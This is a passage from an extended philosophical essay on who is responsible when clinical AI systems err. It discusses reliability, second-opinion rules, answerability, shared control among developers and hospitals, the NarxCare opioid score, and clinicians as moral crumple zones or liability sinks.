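Their definition of reliability is also weaker than a doctor might expect. Under it, the next results of a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has so far been lucky. A system could meet that standard and still be wrong far too often to be used for chemotherapy. Somebody has to decide how many wrong doses are acceptable, which is as much a moral decision as a statistical one.

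### Whether this output is right

A patient wants to know whether his own result is correct, and Matthias objected in 2004 that a success rate, which is an average over other patients, cannot establish this. Dose-AI may be right for 98 patients in 100 and wrong for the one the doctor is treating, and nothing on her screen distinguishes him from the rest.

Part of the reply is that almost everything a doctor relies on, including blood tests and drug trials, also gives her only a frequency among other people, and she is responsible for using it sensibly. In the screening programme, she can act well without knowing whether a particular flag is correct, as long as she knows that it has about a 16% chance of being correct. That chance is high enough to justify another test but too low to justify operating. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's,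 a second positive result raises the chance to about 62%.

A doctor can also ask for an average over a narrower group, and a hospital could report how often the model was right for patients over 75 with kidney disease. Some models can estimate their uncertainty about each output, so the doctor knows which results to check. In their *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma accept Thomas Grote's suggestion that such estimates could serve as a further indicator of reliability, though only in combination with the others.

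This does not fully resolve Dr Parker's disagreement with PE-TER, the imaginary system that recommended a full dose of a blood thinner for a patient with a history of bleeding. She doubted that the system had taken the bleeding into account, and good average performance among elderly patients would not settle that. But if her hospital kept a record of such disputes, it could count what happened to earlier patients when a doctor objected to the drug because of bleeding and the system still recommended it. She could learn a good deal from a hundred such cases about how much weight to give PE-TER's recommendation, provided that the patients whose doctors followed the system resembled those whose doctors overruled it. There will be no such record for a rare combination of problems, so the reliability argument is weakest for the unusual patients about whom doctors most want advice. It works best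 for common decisions with outcomes that someone can check.

### The AI as a second opinion

Kempt and Nagel try to keep the physician responsible by limiting the role of the AI's output. They treat it as a second opinion, which lets software do work that would otherwise need another physician. Under their "rule of disagreement", the physician in charge may go ahead if the output matches her own judgement, and consults a second physician only if it does not. She therefore never has to choose between her judgement and an output she cannot question.

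The rule sends a case to a second physician when the doctor and the AI disagree, which shows that one of them is wrong, but it leaves cases of agreement unchecked. How much that matters depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of the patients who have a disease. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss 1% of these patients and disagree about 18%. If half of the cases each one misses are also missed by the other, they will both miss 5%. If they miss exactly the same patients, they will both miss 10% and never disagree about a patient with the disease, so none of these patients will get a second physician.

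The doctor and the model are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A faint tumour is hard for either to detect, and a model trained on doctors' diagnoses may have learned their errors. The doctor's agreement is also much weaker evidence that the model is right if she saw its answer before forming her own.

The rule would be safer if the doctor recorded her diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, and if the hospital sent a second physician a random sample of the cases where she and the AI agreed. The hospital could then estimate how often both were wrong together. This would do little for patients outside the sample, but it would help the hospital judge how much to rely on such agreement.

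### From believing a result to acting on it

Durán and Jongsma do not think that a reliable output settles what a doctor should do. They describe an algorithm that warns of late-onset sepsis in premature babies. When it shows a raised risk, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can accept the prediction and the principle of acting safely, but disagree about whether it is worse to treat a baby unnecessarily or to treat one late.

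Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that the line between justified belief and justified action is not always clear in medicine. With Dose-AI, for example, believing that a chemotherapy dose is "right" already means accepting some balance between shrinking the tumour and poisoning the patient, and the developers may have set that balance without asking the patient.

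Durán and Jongsma nevertheless hold doctors responsible for using opaque systems. They point out that doctors already answer for how they use MRI scanners, although many could not explain how a scanner works. At a minimum, they expect a doctor to understand the input data and its quality, and to be able to judge whether the output is reasonable. They also think responsibility includes preventing harm as well as answering for it afterwards. Their view still ties responsibility to understanding, which the role argument does not need to do.

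### Answering for harm without being to blame

Giubilini asks what kind of responsibility doctors had before AI, using three kinds distinguished by the philosopher David Shoemaker. An action is *attributable* to someone if it reflects her character or values, as when a driver speeds to get home for a football match and hits a pedestrian. Someone is *answerable* if others may expect her to explain her reasoning. Shoemaker's example is a husband who misses his wife's hint about an anniversary present. Someone is *accountable* if others may demand an explanation from her, or blame or punish her, for breaking a norm that defines their relationship, as when a husband has an affair.

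In cases of blameless harm, Giubilini treats a person as answerable for an outcome if she caused it and had an obligation to prevent it. These two conditions underlie Kiener's explanation of the lorry-driver case. Kiener contrasts the driver with someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it that nobody could have expected. This person also caused the damage, but she owes nothing because she had no obligation to guard against breaking vases.

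Suppose a model misses an early skin cancer, which becomes untreatable. The doctor had a professional obligation to protect the patient from harm, and she contributed to the harm by relying on the model. Kiener holds that she is answerable for it even if she did nothing wrong. She might explain that the model was better than she was at diagnosing skin cancer, so using it was in the patient's interest. If the patient's family, her professional body or a court accepts this explanation, she will face no penalty, but she still had to answer for the harm. English courts have judged such answers by the Bolam test, under which a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper.

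Giubilini does not claim that this closes every responsibility gap. He concludes only that anyone who says AI creates no gap because doctors remain responsible must mean that doctors remain answerable or accountable, not that they are to blame. He also discusses Lang and colleagues, who think there is a gap. They object that a doctor cannot defend herself by saying she met the accepted standard of care, because that standard may be too low. Giubilini replies that this raises the question of what standard patients were owed. If they are owed a minimum level of accuracy that neither doctors nor AI can yet reach, the health system may have to provide more time and money for diagnosis.

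Kiener's first condition fits some kinds of clinical AI better than others. A doctor who chooses to consult a model contributes to what follows. Her contribution is less clear when her hospital runs a sepsis model on every patient and the model raises no alert for one who then dies of sepsis. She did not decide to use the model and may not have thought about it. If she is answerable for the death, it must be because she had a duty to watch for sepsis herself, which has very little to do with the model.

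### When a doctor may rely on the tool

Doctors who must answer for their decisions need to know what standard they have to meet. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, propose a standard of due diligence, with specific duties for everyone who designs, makes, sells or uses a medical AI system. For doctors, they adapt a legal idea called the *principle of confidence*. A driver may assume that other drivers will stop at red lights, and a surgeon may assume that the rest of the team is doing its job, without constantly checking. But if there are clear signs that someone is failing, the driver or surgeon must act to prevent harm.

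On this principle, a doctor may normally trust a system whose designers have tested and certified it. She loses that protection if she uses it for a purpose its certificate does not cover, or keeps using it despite serious and concrete doubts. For example, if its outputs suddenly look very different from usual, she should have someone check it. Verdicchio and Perin think this would discourage both blind acceptance and following the system for legal safety, without making the doctor responsible for every hidden fault.

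Verdicchio and Perin do not extend the principle to opaque models, however, and they illustrate why with two imaging systems. One examines the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. It measures features such as area and thickness, and when it finds an abnormality, it also shows how much the measurements would have to change to count as healthy. A doctor can use those figures to check the result. The other sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. It was trained on images that radiologists had already sorted, without any record of their reasons, and it gives the doctor nothing comparable to check. Verdicchio and Perin call it imprudent to rely on the principle with a system like that, and say the doctor should make her own diagnosis whether or not she sees signs of a fault.

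That seems too strict. Researchers wanted to automate breast density readings because radiologists disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier readings. If each radiologist must reach her own verdict regardless of the software, the disagreement returns. An opaque model can also show the kind of warning sign that Verdicchio and Perin accept for other systems. For example, a doctor who can't see how the model works can still notice a sudden change in how many women it places in the densest category. Blackman reviewed the wider debate and took a more moderate view, finding the case against opaque systems compelling where they act autonomously, but not for every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

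### Reasoning with the patient

In *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, Salloch and Eriksen (2024) argue that laws and guidelines put a human in the loop without specifying what she should do there. They think she should exercise practical judgement together with the patient. They draw on Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which people who reason together are "fellow workers" who listen to one another and accept good points from anyone.

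Most ethical guidelines tell doctors to balance principles such as accuracy, explainability and consent against each other. Salloch and Eriksen object that these principles share no common scale, and that a great deal of one does not make up for a lack of another. A doctor who obtains excellent consent to poor treatment has still failed her patient. They suggest integrating the principles instead, so that each helps determine what the others require and together they can settle questions that one alone leaves open.

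Explainability, for example, depends on who needs the explanation. Some patients may learn enough from hearing that the system looks for patterns in images, that experts labelled those images, and that the designers accepted extra false alarms to miss fewer cancers. The doctor can tell them this without knowing how the model reached its result. But the same explanation would not answer Dr Parker's patient, who would want to know whether the result took his bleeding into account.

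Patients may also supply information that an average leaves out. Salloch and Eriksen mention programs that predict a patient's risk of misusing opioids. A high score could lead a doctor to disbelieve someone in real pain and refuse him treatment. If she treats him as a partner in the reasoning, she has to ask for his account and take it as evidence. Salloch and Eriksen hope that having to give patients reasons will also make doctors less likely to follow software uncritically, but they offer no trial of this. They accept that some patients cannot take part, such as a patient with sepsis who is unconscious in intensive care, and they insist that those who do take part do not become liable for the result.

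### Whether this is fair, and whether it satisfies tracing

Answerability requires less of a doctor than blame does. Few people would think it unfair to expect the lorry driver to speak to the child's family, even though he is in that position only through bad luck. And a doctor chose a profession with such duties. The International Code of Medical Ethics states that physicians "must take responsibility for their individual medical decisions". Patients also need someone to ask, and that will usually be the doctor they have met.

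It would be unfair to demand an explanation that nobody can find. A reasonable duty to explain covers what the doctor was able to know: why she used the model, how well it had done with similar patients, what else she checked, and who can investigate further. If the model missed a patient's skin cancer, she can honestly say that she does not know why, but she has less excuse if she never asked how often it fails.

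Whether a doctor can know these things depends largely on other people. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) sets out three conditions for a doctor using AI to make her own decisions. She needs enough information about the system and its outputs, the skill to fit an output into a clinical decision, and the freedom to depart from it when she has good reason. The paper defends this freedom only because it helps patients, so a doctor has no right to ignore a tool proven to serve her patient better, although she may reject a particular recommendation. A hospital violates these conditions if it keeps error rates from its doctors or makes it hard for them to reject the software's recommendations. If it then holds them responsible for the results, it makes them answer for its own choices, and they may become a liability sink, taking the legal blame for failures they had little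 control over.

The reliability argument can satisfy the tracing condition, which requires someone who understands what a system can do and accepts that others may blame her for its effects. A doctor who knows a model's intended use, tested population, error rates and known failures understands well what it can do. If she uses it on the wrong patients, it is fair to blame her.

The role argument cannot satisfy tracing by itself. In the earlier X-ray example, the duty doctor accepted responsibility for her patients but believed the model worked at any age. If it missed a child's collapsed lung, she would owe the parents an explanation and an apology, which would partly close the moral accountability gap. Tracing would still fail, because the engineers who knew about the limit thought it was the hospital's concern. The doctor's sense of duty could have protected the child only if someone had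 told her that the engineers had used no children's films.

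## The view that control is shared among developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients

In the X-ray example, the engineers knew they had used no children's films, but the duty doctor was the one who saw the patients. People who think control is shared regard this division of knowledge as normal. They therefore ask whether the whole arrangement of software, people and rules is under control, and treat the clinician's control of the software as only one part of the answer.

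Pozzi and Santoni de Sio hold this view partly because clinicians use AI to form beliefs about patients, so the people in control need knowledge as well as the power to intervene, and no single person has all of that knowledge. Some of these people also have power over others. A doctor may have an override button, but she has less control if her manager penalises her for rejecting an output. One hospital may therefore have a model under control while another running the same software does not.

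*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) divides responsibility as one might for any complex technology. The designer is responsible for how the AI performs, the physician and the institution share responsibility for using it, and the physician is responsible for acting on its output. This is a sensible start, but "design" and "use" each cover several decisions that different people may make.

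### Building the tracing chain

The developers of a model that warns of sepsis on a hospital's wards, for example, first choose the *training target*, which is what the model learns to predict. Medical records rarely show exactly when sepsis began, so the developers might use the time when a doctor ordered antibiotics. The model would then learn to predict when doctors suspect sepsis, and might do best on patients whose doctors had already noticed it.

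In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues described a widely used American algorithm with a badly chosen target. It selected patients for extra care by using their past health costs as a measure of need. Because Black patients had had poorer access to care, the algorithm was biased against them. Whoever chooses a target must understand what it leaves out and for which patients, and must tell the hospital, because a doctor could see hundreds of alerts without discovering the omission.

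Next, someone sets the threshold, the probability at which the alert goes off. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis:

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis whom the model flags | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Other patients whom the model flags | 38 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| Alerts that are right | 30 of 68 (44%) | 45 of 235 (19%) |

The low threshold catches 15 more patients and causes 152 more false alarms, or about ten for each extra patient. Whether the extra alarms are justified depends on how much an early warning helps and how many nurses are free to respond. The developers know the model's error rates and the hospital knows its staffing, so choosing well requires information from both. If the hospital keeps the supplier's default because nobody there knew they could change it, nobody has decided whether that threshold suits its patients.

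The managers who buy and configure the system need to know how the patients in its tests differ from their own. They also decide who receives an alert, whether a doctor must justify dismissing it, and what happens to her if she is wrong to dismiss it. These decisions largely determine how free she is to disagree with the system.

The clinician who receives the alert needs to know the model's limits, including that a patient without an alert may still have sepsis. She must also accept that others may blame her if she ignores a warning for no good reason.

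Information also has to get back to the developers. A nurse may notice that alerts come too late for patients on dialysis, but she cannot change the training target. She needs someone at the hospital to report the problem to, and that person needs a way to reach the developers.

### A patient who could not correct her score

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio test the theory on NarxCare, software that gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for a patient's risk of opioid addiction or misuse. The full list of inputs is not public, but according to a 2022 article by the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, they include a history of sexual assault, a criminal record and the distance a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy. Long journeys may suggest that someone is visiting many doctors to collect drugs, but people in rural areas make them for ordinary care. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also cite research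 in which 20% of the patients flagged for apparent "doctor shopping" had cancer.

In 2021, the journalist Maia Szalavitz reported the case of a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease of the tissue around the womb. A hospital discharged her because of a high score, without giving her a chance to explain why she might need the drugs. Her pet's medication, listed in her record, later turned out to have raised the score.

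This is a tracking failure. Doctors have good reason to refuse opioids to someone likely to misuse them, but a pet's prescription is not evidence of likely misuse. If the arrangement had responded to the doctors' reasons, a short conversation with the patient could have changed the decision.

Removing the pet's medicine from the record would correct one score, and better inputs would correct others. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that such corrections would not be enough, because only the patient can supply some relevant facts, such as why she travels so far or how she lives with her pain. They accept that patients' testimony may matter less in radiology, where the image supplies most of what the software needs.

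The doctor is formally free to ignore the score, but Oliva points out that a doctor who prescribes opioids to a high-scoring patient risks legal liability and even losing her licence. Clinicians interviewed by Leichtling and colleagues (2017) said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying prescription records, except for acute conditions they could verify. Someone with chronic pain would therefore have difficulty persuading them to prescribe.

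Pozzi and Santoni de Sio compare the way doctors follow scores to automation bias, with the law reinforcing it. The comparison is a little misleading, because a doctor may be quite sure that a score is wrong and follow it anyway to protect herself. Training her to be more critical would therefore not help much. She needs some assurance that she will not lose her licence for a well-reasoned prescription.

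Oliva also objects that officials count the system as efficient if prescriptions fall, even if patients who lose their medication become seriously depressed, kill themselves or turn to illegal drugs. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio draw here on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought that different spheres of life have their own standards of justice. In their view, managers are judging medical care by the standards of business.

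NarxCare could be defended as tracking the reasons of legislators who wanted fewer opioid prescriptions during an addiction crisis, but only if they wanted fewer prescriptions regardless of the harm to patients. They presumably wanted fewer *harmful* prescriptions, and refusing pain relief because of a pet's medicine doesn't serve that aim. The original theory allows an appeal to legislators' reasons because it leaves open whose reasons count, but Pozzi and Santoni de Sio warn against treating the reasons of the most powerful people as the relevant ones.

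### Three constraints on what patients can contribute

*Epistemic injustice* is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging someone as a knower. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word too little credit, as when a doctor discounts a woman's report of pain because he believes women exaggerate. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make sense of an experience because society has no concept for it, as happened to women with postpartum depression before medicine recognised it.

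Pozzi and Santoni de Sio connect this to tracking, because an arrangement cannot respond to a patient's reasons if those reasons never reach anyone who could act on them. They identify three constraints that keep patients' reasons from reaching such people.

The *objectification constraint* applies when clinicians treat the patient as a source of data rather than as someone who can tell them things. NarxCare makes this easy, because a doctor can read a patient's pharmacy history without asking her about it.

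The *capacity constraint* is psychological. A patient whom doctors repeatedly disbelieve may lose confidence in what she knows about her own body and eventually become less able to explain it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio compare this to Iris Marion Young's argument that girls throw a ball differently because of the social expectations they have absorbed, not because of their biology. They also cite interviews by Hildebran and colleagues showing that clinicians who saw a worrying record often cut the conversation with the patient short or did not mention the record.

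Under the *self-silencing constraint*, the patient could explain herself but chooses not to. She expects the doctor to care only about what he can measure, so she confirms or denies symptoms and keeps the rest to herself. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this "testimonial smothering". It can happen even with a sympathetic doctor, if the patient has learned from earlier encounters to expect dismissal.

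The evidence for these constraints is uneven. The interviews were about prescription-monitoring records in general, so they do not show how much the score itself adds. For the other two constraints, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue mostly from plausibility, and they cite no study that measured whether patients say less after a high score. Self-silencing would be hard to detect, since a patient who has given up explaining herself is unlikely to file a complaint, so a low number of complaints does not prove that a hospital's system responds to patients.

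### The proposed remedy

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio want patients and clinicians to have real power over the design, introduction and use of medical AI, rather than just being invited to meetings. Critics in the "design justice" movement call much participatory design "extractive", because designers use what people tell them to answer questions the designers had already chosen. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio call for long-term public research programmes, for universities, companies and local communities to develop systems together, and for governments to regulate the power of large technology companies.

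These are large reforms, and a hospital using a risk score today can do little with them. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio leave concrete proposals to future research, so the complaint they made about Braun and colleagues can also be made about their own remedy.

Still, their case suggests some smaller steps. A hospital could let patients see and correct the data behind a score, and require a doctor to ask for the patient's explanation before refusing treatment. Regulators could protect doctors who record a good reason for departing from the score. To see whether patients' reasons have any effect, the hospital could then check how often true and relevant explanations changed the decision.

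### Who has to satisfy tracing

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio keep the minimum that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set in 2018, "at least one human along the chain of design and operation", but restrict it in a footnote. They argue that it is not enough to trace responsibility to just anyone who is legally responsible for a system, such as a lawmaker. Physicians must hold control, because lawmakers cannot account for the responsibilities that arise when a doctor, a patient and an AI interact.

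A hospital's head of informatics is a better test of this restriction than lawmakers, since few lawmakers would understand the software well enough to satisfy the 2018 condition either. If she understands NarxCare thoroughly and accepts blame for its effects, while the doctors follow it without question, tracing is satisfied under the 2018 formula but not under the newer one. The newer result seems right here, because she never meets the patients and cannot learn about the pet's medicine.

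But the restriction is too strict if it requires a physician to control every output. An eye-screening program might issue accurate results without anyone reviewing each case, while someone accountable for the program monitors it carefully. It would be odd if a theory that allows control from a distance implied that nobody controls this program.

It would be better to apply tracing separately to each important decision in the chain, including the training target, the threshold, the purchase and the response to the patient. For each one, someone who could have chosen differently should understand the decision and answer for it. When a doctor and patient decide on treatment together, the doctor has to be the person who answers for the response to the patient.

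Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, distinguish *human control*, the immediate ability to intervene on a particular output, from *human oversight*, the arrangements by which people govern the AI's use, and *final decision authority*, formal responsibility for the clinical decision. The head of informatics has oversight. A doctor using NarxCare has final authority but, because of the legal risk, rather little control. When Pozzi and Santoni de Sio say that physicians must hold control, they are therefore asking hospitals and lawmakers to change her position, since agreeing to blame her for the decision does not give her control over it.

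### Accepting responsibility without being to blame

Beck, Gerndt and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful human control in shared medical decision making*, think that people who decide with the help of AI may need to be responsible, and feel responsible, if medicine is to keep up its standards. But it may be wrong to hold someone responsible who does not fully understand how the machine reached its suggestion or how good its training data was. They would first organise the decision so that it becomes acceptable to hold the human responsible, while preserving the authority of both doctor and patient. A hospital reverses this order if its policy declares doctors responsible before it has considered what they know.

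Even a well-organised decision can lead to harm that nobody deserves blame for. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI that has a better record than he does reports with high confidence that it is benign. He has disagreed with the AI before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Without the AI, the radiologist would have trusted his own judgement.

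The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci would say that the radiologist remains responsible because he chose to delegate. On his view, a hospital that uses software to run a lottery for scarce treatment is as responsible for the result as if its staff had thrown darts at a board. Lang and colleagues reply that the hospital had already decided to hold a lottery, whereas the radiologist used the AI to work out what to do. They also object that many people helped to cause the outcome, and that causing a harm is not sufficient for moral responsibility. This second objection is a good one against assigning responsibility by causation alone, but it is weaker against the tracing condition, which requires more than a causal link.

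"Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI: Shared Responsibilization as a Solution" (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) identifies four gaps in responsibility that an opaque model may create. It proposes that the people involved voluntarily take responsibility where these gaps arise, which it calls *shared responsibilization*.

| Gap | What people cannot fully do | Who should take it on |
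|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foresee when and for whom the model will be wrong, and prevent the harm | Developers and their companies |
| Explanatory | Tell the patient how or why the model reached its output | The hospital and its clinicians |
| Retrospective accountability | Answer for harm afterwards, for example through compensation | The hospital and its clinicians |
| Corrective | Prevent the same error from happening again | Developers and their companies |

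Lang and colleagues follow Kiener in thinking that a person can take on responsibility by saying so. "It was my fault" may be a confession or an offer to bear a burden that belongs to nobody. They classify taking on such a burden as *forced supererogation*, a term from Shlomo Cohen. Accepting the burden is especially praiseworthy, refusing it is wrong but not blameworthy, and there is no acceptable middle course.

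Lang and colleagues argue that refusing is wrong because everyone involved chose to build, buy or use a model knowing that it would sometimes be wrong in ways nobody could explain. They borrow Holly Smith's idea of a "benighting act", by which a person culpably worsens her own knowledge. Since doing without the model would mean relying on fallible human judgement, they conclude that either choice leaves people culpably ignorant of something. That fits badly with their claim that nobody is to blame for the resulting harm. It would be more consistent to say that the ignorance was foreseeable and that people accepted it for a good reason, which would still explain why they owe the patient something.

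Their division of labour also needs some adjustment. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) notes that AI companies have little or no control over where their systems end up, and sometimes lack expertise in the field. A supplier may not hear that a hospital has opened a children's ward, so the hospital has to help anticipate errors. But a hospital cannot explain a model's error just by accepting responsibility for explaining it. Lang and colleagues suggest that the radiologist tell the patient that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, and apologise for the serious harm that followed. This would honestly explain his own decision, but not the model's error. Giubilini accordingly describes the proposal as shared answerability.

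An apology after the event also comes too late to give anyone control, but accepting responsibility beforehand can help. For example, a developer who promises in the contract to investigate every serious error has a reason to set up a way of hearing about them.

Wiliński and Ranisch, in *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, worry that without clear conditions doctors may become scapegoats, or blame may fall more or less at random. They argue that doctors can, and perhaps should, assume responsibility for outcomes caused by AI by extending their existing obligations to patients. But this is meaningful only if the doctor has the expertise to fulfil her duties and the responsibility fits her professional role, whose duties and limits depend on her specialty. For example, a radiologist might meaningfully accept responsibility for trusting an AI that reads scans, while a family doctor who only receives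 the report could not.

These conditions resemble the two parts of tracing, which are understanding and acceptance. However, medical expertise does not include knowledge of a particular model, so a hospital would still have to supply that knowledge. The NarxCare doctor shows that freedom matters too. She may be an expert in pain, acting within her role, and still feel unable to prescribe what she thinks best.

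### Whether shared responsibility belongs to nobody

One risk of sharing control is that everyone will assume someone else is dealing with the problem. *Data over dialogue* (2025) adds that people can exploit this confusion. If a hospital talks about "trusting" its AI as it would a colleague, clinicians, managers and companies can more easily distance themselves from any harm that follows.

Adding people to the chain of responsibility can make patients less safe if each person's sense of duty falls too far. Suppose a person who knows she alone is responsible for reporting a fault has a 50% chance of doing so. If four people share the task and each has only a 10% chance, because each expects the others to act, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If each has a 20% chance, it rises to about 59%, which is higher than for one person alone.

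Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, take this danger seriously but do not think it inevitable. They discuss a "digital tumour board" for breast cancer. An ordinary tumour board is a meeting where specialists such as oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons plan a patient's treatment. The digital version learns from physicians' past decisions and scores the options of radiation, surgery and systemic therapy (treatment that reaches the whole body). If a bad recommendation harms a patient, those who might be responsible include the developers, the software company, the hospital and even the people whose data went into the model.

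Bleher and Braun call this *diffusion* of responsibility, and think a responsibility gap results from managing it badly. Hospitals already have experience with diffusion. In Germany, for example, the attending physician, the medical director and the hospital may each have to answer for a poor outcome, depending on their contracts. Bleher and Braun even see diffusion as an opportunity to share responsibility more fairly.

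This view is convincing if each person has a defined part, but much less so if everybody is vaguely responsible for everything. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study about a heart-disease tool, notes that few writers have said how clinicians and developers should divide responsibility. Most of its respondents thought healthcare professionals should be fully responsible, although some cardiologists hesitated because of the tool's opacity and possible errors.

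Xu and colleagues are more concerned about influence spreading across developers, hospitals and clinicians while professional accountability stays with the individual physician. The physician is then responsible for a decision shaped by a system she has little say over. A hospital can at least name the person responsible for each decision in the chain and make someone responsible for the handovers between them, though who should bear the legal cost is a separate question.

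It can also keep better records. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) starts from the principle that accountability depends on what each party can know and control. It describes Decision2Care, a system that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave each option. A clinician can approve, change or reject the order the system proposes. After a missed diagnosis, a reviewer could go through the case step by step to see whether the clinician had the crucial result at the time. The evaluation has so far used only past cases, so nobody yet knows whether clinicians would use the record or patients would benefit. The record would also need to show who chose the threshold and the settings, or a reviewer would see only the clinician's part.

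### What explanations give patients

*Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* treats the patient as a principal, someone who delegates a task and can demand an account of it, and everyone else as the patient's agent. Because patients do not distinguish between the many people behind an AI system, the paper treats those people as a single group that owes the patient an answer. This is a good reason not to send a harmed patient from the doctor to the hospital to the supplier. But patients have little control if they cannot see what their agents are doing or make them change it.

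Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explaining an AI's output can make this problem worse rather than solve it. They discuss explanations that software produces after a decision, such as which fact mattered most or what would have led to a different result. These may suggest that the person affected could have controlled the outcome and therefore bears some responsibility for it. Developers decide what the explanation contains and could use it to shift blame away from themselves. Lima and colleagues use "patients" for anyone subject to an algorithm's decision, including job applicants, so their argument is not specific to medicine.

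This might happen with an opioid score. Suppose a patient learns from the software that her long trips to the pharmacy raised her score and that using a nearer one would lower it. If she lives in the country, there may be no nearer one. When a doctor later refuses her pain relief, the staff may feel that she had fair warning, even though the explanation gave her no way to lower her score.

Other explanations are useful. If the woman with endometriosis had seen a list of the drugs behind her score, she might have recognised her pet's medicine. Lima and colleagues themselves think explainable systems are necessary, but they want models that people can understand directly and binding regulation to stop developers from escaping responsibility.

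Pozzi and Santoni de Sio say that patients are entitled to some control and credit Beck and colleagues with the same view, but they leave open whether the patient's role has anything to do with tracing. In most cases it should not. Tracking already requires the arrangement to respond to what patients know and want. Including them in tracing as well would mean expecting sick people to understand the software and accept blame for its effects. Reading an explanation and signing a form does not make a patient responsible for the model, though she is responsible for any deliberate lie she tells her doctor. If she finds her pet's medicine on the list, someone at the hospital must still have the authority to remove it and the duty to reconsider her treatment.

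## The view that clinician review is often control in name only

Toro-Tobon (2026) argues in *Clinician in the loop* that regulators are moving responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In the paper's example, an endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a biopsy he doesn't need. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify leaving the lump alone. And if the tool was right, she has delayed a cancer diagnosis and may face a legal claim.

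The endocrinologist formally has control because she is an expert, can see the scan herself, and can reject the output. But agreeing takes almost no effort, while disagreeing takes time and exposes her to legal risk, so over hundreds of patients her decisions are likely to move closer to the tool's. People who hold this view think many required sign-offs work the same way, and that they give a harmed patient someone to blame without giving anyone control. An interpretable model would not solve this problem, because a doctor who fully understands an error may still leave it uncorrected if correcting it takes too much time or carries too much legal risk.

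### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that a human operator can end up taking the blame when a complex system fails, even if they had little control over it. Elish called such an operator a *moral crumple zone* because they protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to two junior pilots who had mostly flown highly automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The nose then rose so far that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started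 again. American news reports led with the pilots' mistakes. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not on this plane.

Elish accepts that the pilots made the fatal mistake, but she objects that only they were blamed, when other people had decided what they would practise and what the cockpit would show them. American regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. By that standard, if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Something similar could happen in medicine if regulators approve a model on its performance alone and then blame the doctor when its use goes wrong.

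Elish also describes a medical case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The screens showed an error, as if the machine had delivered no dose, so the technicians could learn of an overdose only if a patient reported pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first, and by then investigators had found the manufacturer at fault.

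A doctor who has to approve each output and can reject it is more like the pilots than the technicians, because people can say afterwards that she should have noticed the error. Requiring her approval may make her easier to blame without making errors easier to find. This is an inference from a few famous accidents, and Elish was writing about how the public assigns blame, not how courts do.

### The clinician as a liability sink

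Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, apply Elish's idea to legal liability. They call a doctor a *liability sink* when she absorbs blame the way a heat sink draws heat away from a machine.

Lawton and colleagues describe software that reads a diabetic patient's electronic record and recommends insulin. The doctor can accept the recommendation or replace it with her own decision. She may not know that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and seeing its recommendation may make her doubt her own judgment. NHS England nevertheless requires a health professional to make the final decision, and warns that she may be legally accountable for it. Lawton and colleagues think this turns the doctor into a "sense check" on the machine and leaves her less room to do what she does best, fitting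 treatment to the individual patient.

According to Lawton and colleagues, software that counts as clinical support is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than software that counts as diagnostic. Suppliers therefore have a commercial reason to keep a doctor between the software and the patient, whether or not she can catch its mistakes.

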